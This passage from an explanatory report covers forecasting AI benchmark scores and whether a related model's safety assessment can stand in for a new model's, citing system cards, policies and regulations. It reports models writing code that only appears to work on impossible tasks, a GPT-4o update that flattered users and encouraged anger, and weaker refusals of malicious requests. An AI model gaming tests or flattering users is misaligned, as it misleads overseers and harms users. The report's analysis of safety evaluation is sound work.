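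All four tests in the table reward reasoning. The parent is probably a better guide on tests of obscure facts, because a model with 32 billion parameters can't store as much knowledge as R1 can with 671 billion. The distilled model closed 87% of the gap between the Qwen relative and R1 on AIME but only 58% on GPQA, perhaps because GPQA needs specialist knowledge as well as reasoning.

A forecaster can easily miss the teacher because base-model tags and weight comparisons identify only the parent. DeepSeek included the teacher's name in the names of its R1-Distill models. It also used R1 to train V3, but this appears in V3's technical report, not in the model's name.

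### When the new model is better than all the known ones

Many new models matter because they are stronger than any earlier model. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods for predicting the scores of such models, using 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. They gave every method up to 50 graded answers from the new model, so this was prediction with query access, not a strict cold start.

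They split the models into known and new ones in two ways. In the first, they drew both groups at random from the same pool. In the second, the weakest half of the models were known and the strongest 30% were new. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models | New models stronger than all known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
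| Regression from 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| GP-IRT (estimates ability and question difficulty) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (sample score with a correction) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models were similar to earlier ones, the regression's error was more than a third lower than the error from averaging a plain sample of answers. When they were stronger, its error was about three times as large as the plain sample's. Asking more questions barely reduced the regression's error. With 200 answers from each new model, it was still off by 11.1 points, while averaging those answers was off by 2.0.

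Part of the reason is probably that a regression pulls unusual results towards the average. Suppose the known models average 40% and typically differ from that by 7 points. A score on 50 questions also has a random error of about 7 points, so the regression halves any difference from the average. It predicts 47% for a model that gets 54% on the sample, which is a sensible allowance for luck, but it predicts only 65% for a much stronger model that gets 90%.

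AIPW, short for *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, avoids most of this problem. It starts with the new model's real score on the sample and uses the known models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard selection of questions:

forecast = sample score + (1 − n/N) × (predicted score on the other questions − predicted score on the sample).

Here n is the number of questions in the sample and N is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 90% on a sample of 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000, and a regression based on the known models predicts 70% on those questions and 66% on the rest. The forecast is 90 + 0.95 × (66 − 70) = 86.2%. The regression's prediction was 20 points too low on the sample. If it is about equally low on the other questions, the two errors cancel when 70 is subtracted from 66.

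On the stronger models, AIPW beat the plain sample score on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the gain was small. Averaging the scores on 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50 questions.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how similar each new model was to the known ones. They counted how often two models were right or wrong on the same questions, then removed the agreement expected by chance:

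similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each get 80% right would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Except for the plain sample, nearly every method, including AIPW, tended to have larger errors for models with low similarity. If a model succeeds and fails on different questions than other models do, its score can therefore be hard to predict even when it falls within the known range.

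### Preference-trained and top-ranked models in STAR

In the same held-out tests of STAR that revealed the trouble with MoE models, Wang and colleagues also covered a change of training method and a jump in ability. One test hid all scores for 30 models trained on human preferences. Their developers had used either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people would prefer, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The other hid all scores for the 20 best models.

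| Hidden models | Method | MAE | RMSE | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 RLHF or DPO models | Plain PMF | 10.32 | 13.15 | 52.28 |
| | PMF with description features | 7.94 | 10.14 | 61.46 |
| | Full STAR | 7.33 | 9.55 | 63.53 |
| 20 top models | Plain PMF | 12.35 | 14.09 | 62.31 |
| | PMF with description features | 8.93 | 10.71 | 67.50 |
| | Full STAR | 7.79 | 9.71 | 70.70 |

Features from the models' descriptions cut the average error by 2.4 points for the preference-trained models and 3.4 for the top models, whereas they had raised it by 0.9 for MoE models. The two improvements are also less likely to be luck than the MoE result. If the features' effect had a standard deviation of 3 points across models, as in the earlier calculation for the MoE test, the standard error would be about 0.5 points for 30 models and 0.7 for 20, and both improvements are several times larger than that.

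The result for the top models doesn't contradict the failure that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found. Plain PMF predicts the benchmark average, which is bound to be too low for models chosen because they scored well. To do better, the features only had to show that these models resembled other strong ones. Wang and colleagues also chose the models by rank, not by release date, so the matrix could still contain slightly weaker siblings from the same generation. A forecaster predicting scores for a real new frontier model does not have those siblings to draw on. Even with this help, full STAR missed by almost 8 points.

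The preference-training result is weak evidence about reasoning training, because RLHF and DPO mostly change how a model answers, and many of the other 255 models had probably had similar training. A fairer test of a change in training like R1's would leave out every reasoning model and predict their scores from the remaining models.

### When progress itself speeds up

Forecasts based on past gains can fail if the pace of progress changes, even without a visible change in training method. The recent large gains on SWE-bench Verified may reflect such a change in pace, but one large gain in each product line is too little evidence to establish it.

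When progress speeds up, the error in a forecast that adds the average past gain to the latest score depends on the release schedule. Suppose earlier versions of Alder came out every six months and gained 6 points each. If progress doubles in speed, a version released after another six months should gain 12 points, and the forecast will be 6 points too low. If the developer instead starts releasing every three months, each version should still gain 6 points and the forecast will still work. Gains per month are therefore a safer basis for forecasts than gains per release.

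An average also reacts slowly. After four steps of 6 points and one of 12, it is 7.2, so the next forecast would be almost 5 points too low if the next step were also 12. Giving recent steps more weight reduces this error but makes the forecast more sensitive to one lucky release.

Claude Opus scores on SWE-bench Verified give a rough idea of how much it would help to adjust a forecast for faster progress. The last three releases before Opus 5 failed 8%, 17% and 37% fewer tasks than their predecessors, an average of 21%. Applying that average to Opus 5 gives a forecast of 90.9%, and doubling the average gives 93.3%. Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so the adjustment would have closed less than half of the gap between the first forecast and the actual score.

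## When a related model's safety assessment stands in for a new one

Before releasing a frontier model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. Some of these tests take much more work than a benchmark. In an uplift trial, for example, researchers measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. If the new model resembles one the developer has already tested, the developer may skip such trials and rely on the earlier results. This relies on the same inference as copying a related model's benchmark score, but a mistake could lead the developer to release a dangerous model with safeguards that are too weak.

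### How close is close enough?

Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 update to Claude Opus 4, shows how a developer makes this decision. Anthropic's policy at the time required comprehensive safety tests only for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had them. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) says a model met that standard if either its gain on automated tests was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar work had accumulated. *Effective compute* counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, so tripling both compute and training efficiency raises it ninefold.

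Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. The policy stated that in such cases "no further testing is necessary". The company ran automated tests anyway, but no uplift trials, sessions with expert attackers or new tests by outside government partners.

Neither trigger is still in force. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on 2 December 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) works differently:

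| | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the new model with | The last model to have comprehensive tests | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Gain that triggers action | 4× effective compute | "Significantly more capable", with no figure |
| Time that triggers action | Six months' worth of fine-tuning | None for a single model, but a report on all deployed models every three to six months |
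| Required action | Comprehensive safety tests | A published analysis of the model's risks |

The new comparison matters when a developer releases many small updates. Suppose three updates each multiply effective compute by 1.6. The third model then has 1.6³ ≈ 4.1 times the effective compute of the starting model, so the old rule would have required full tests. Under the current rule, Anthropic can compare each model with the one before it, as long as it has published an analysis of the earlier model, so each gain might look too small to be significant. The regular reports limit this problem because they must cover every deployed model, however small its gain. Anthropic may still assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

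An earlier version of the policy depended more directly on forecasting. It called for tests with a safety buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

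### The case for testing less

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is reasonable if a stronger model has already been tested thoroughly and the safeguards designed for it are in place. Frequent deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and it later extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

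The voluntary tests of Opus 4.1 support this argument:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology (score from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task (score from 0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software repairs, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybench security challenges, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |

Copying Opus 4's results would have predicted the new model's results well, and Anthropic concluded that the new model remained below the thresholds for stronger protections in every area it tested. But the company knows this only because it ran the automated tests. The result supports using cheap tests to decide whether expensive ones are necessary more strongly than it supports running no tests at all.

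### Is a smaller sibling less dangerous?

Google tests its large Pro models for critical capability levels, its term for abilities that could cause severe harm. For a smaller model, it may cite the larger one's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* states that Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which reached none of these levels, so "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model with an earlier version number. That comparison also assumes that the newer small model is not more capable than the older large one.

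Smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones on particular tasks. In Google's launch results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. A model can therefore be "less capable" overall but better at a particular ability, and each critical capability level concerns a particular ability. This result doesn't show that Google's conclusion was wrong, because the benchmark tests software repair rather than weapons knowledge.

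According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. However, it also fell short of Anthropic's larger recent models on measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. A larger related model's results can therefore indicate the upper limit of what a smaller model can do, but they are a poor guide to how it will behave.

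With Claude Opus 5, the order itself was unclear. Opus 5 is cheaper than Mythos 5, which was Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The table also includes Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, where Anthropic gives a figure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Speed-up on a hard model-training task | – | 14.2× | 8.4× |
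| Anthropic's combined capability index | – | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Complete software exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The difference on the combined index is well within the margin of error, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model for developing new biological weapons. Its most concrete published evidence is an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and the other delivered none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

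There were three runs in total, and both Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model. Anthropic also gave the conclusion that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5 as its reason for running only automated biology tests. But the company acknowledges that automated tests may miss gains in real research productivity, which trials with people can measure better. The argument for skipping those trials was therefore weakest on whether the model improves research productivity.

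A model's price also affects how dangerous it is. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts the comparison with Mythos provided Anthropic has confirmed that half the price and a higher speed make no difference. The exploit results suggest they could. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts, five at each of 41 vulnerabilities under two conditions. Opus 5 succeeded in 24% of them and Mythos 5 in 32%. But if an attempt with Opus 5 costs half as much, an attacker can make two for the price of one with Mythos 5. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.76² ≈ 42%. Real attempts are not independent, since some vulnerabilities are much harder than others, so the true advantage would be smaller and might disappear. Even so, two models can rank differently by success per dollar than by success per attempt.

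### Is a successor about as capable?

Opus 4.1 was about as capable as Opus 4, but Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity and attributes its skill to general improvement. A forecaster who checked the documentation for a new training method would have found no warning of such a large jump.

A finer measure on the same test changed much less. The test awards up to 16 flags for progress towards an exploit, and in the condition that encouraged models to keep trying, the average rose from 5.6 to 10.1. A model must get every necessary step right to complete an exploit, so a moderate improvement on each step can greatly increase the completion rate. For example, if an exploit has ten steps, a model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 87%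 of the time completes about 25%. These completion rates are close to those of the two models, though Anthropic did not give this explanation. When safety depends on a model failing at long tasks, the success rate on individual steps gives earlier warning than the number of completed tasks.

Anthropic ran these tests before the release and gave Opus 5 stronger cyber safeguards than Opus 4.8 had. The new safeguards largely match those of Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, except that they let users search source code for vulnerabilities. The case supports testing successor models even when nothing obvious has changed in their training.

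### Do the old precautions still fit?

A developer can also keep a predecessor's safeguards. Opus 4.1 kept Opus 4's AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include security against theft of the model's weights and measures against misuse for weapons. This is more cautious than assuming a model is harmless and skipping tests, because the safeguards stay in place even if the forecast is slightly wrong. They may still be too weak for a much stronger successor.

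A model of similar ability is sometimes a better source of precautions than the previous release in the product line. Opus 5 kept the biological safeguards of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company gave that model the expanded biological safeguards from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which are closer to it in ability.

Safeguards also depend partly on the model's own behaviour, which can get worse as its abilities improve. In tests of agents without the extra protections Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on the topic of biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. If Anthropic had reused Opus 5's results for Opus 5.5, it would have missed both the improvement and the declines.

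Even when two models behave alike, the earlier model's assessment may contain mistakes. Anthropic gives models impossible coding tasks to see whether they cheat, for example by writing code that only appears to work. It originally reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of these tasks when instructed not to. While preparing the Opus 4.1 results, it found an error and corrected the figure to 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%. The two models did behave similarly, but copying the original figure would have put Opus 4.1's cheating rate at 5% instead of 18%.

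An assessment can also become outdated without any change to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The reason was greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but it lists among its limitations that behaviour may change suddenly with scale. If a new discovery weakens an older model's assessment, every later assessment that relies on it needs to be reviewed.

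OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of an incremental release that unexpectedly changed a model's behaviour. The update reached ChatGPT users on 25 April and made the model excessively flattering. The model endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI later explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of its release tests measured flattery. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had the same name and roughly the same abilities as its predecessor, so a rule based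 on compute or benchmark gains would probably not have required more tests.

### What the rules allow

Legislators have adopted parts of the companies' approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes voluntary safety frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The European and Californian rules both have to cover new models that resemble old ones.

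The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code's publication. For a given risk, a new model qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

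- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

Independent outside experts do not need to evaluate a qualifying model for that risk. The developer still has to run the benchmarks, because a smaller parameter count or a similar name is not enough evidence under the code. If Mythos 5 were the reference model, Opus 5's higher score on virology questions would count against Opus 5 qualifying unless Anthropic could show that the gain was minor and did not increase the risk.

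California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. A developer could choose a definition based on added compute, which is easy to apply but would probably exclude an update like the one to GPT-4o.

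The European conditions mention behavioural tendencies, but only differences that the developer knows about. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it could not have learned about this difference from its test results.
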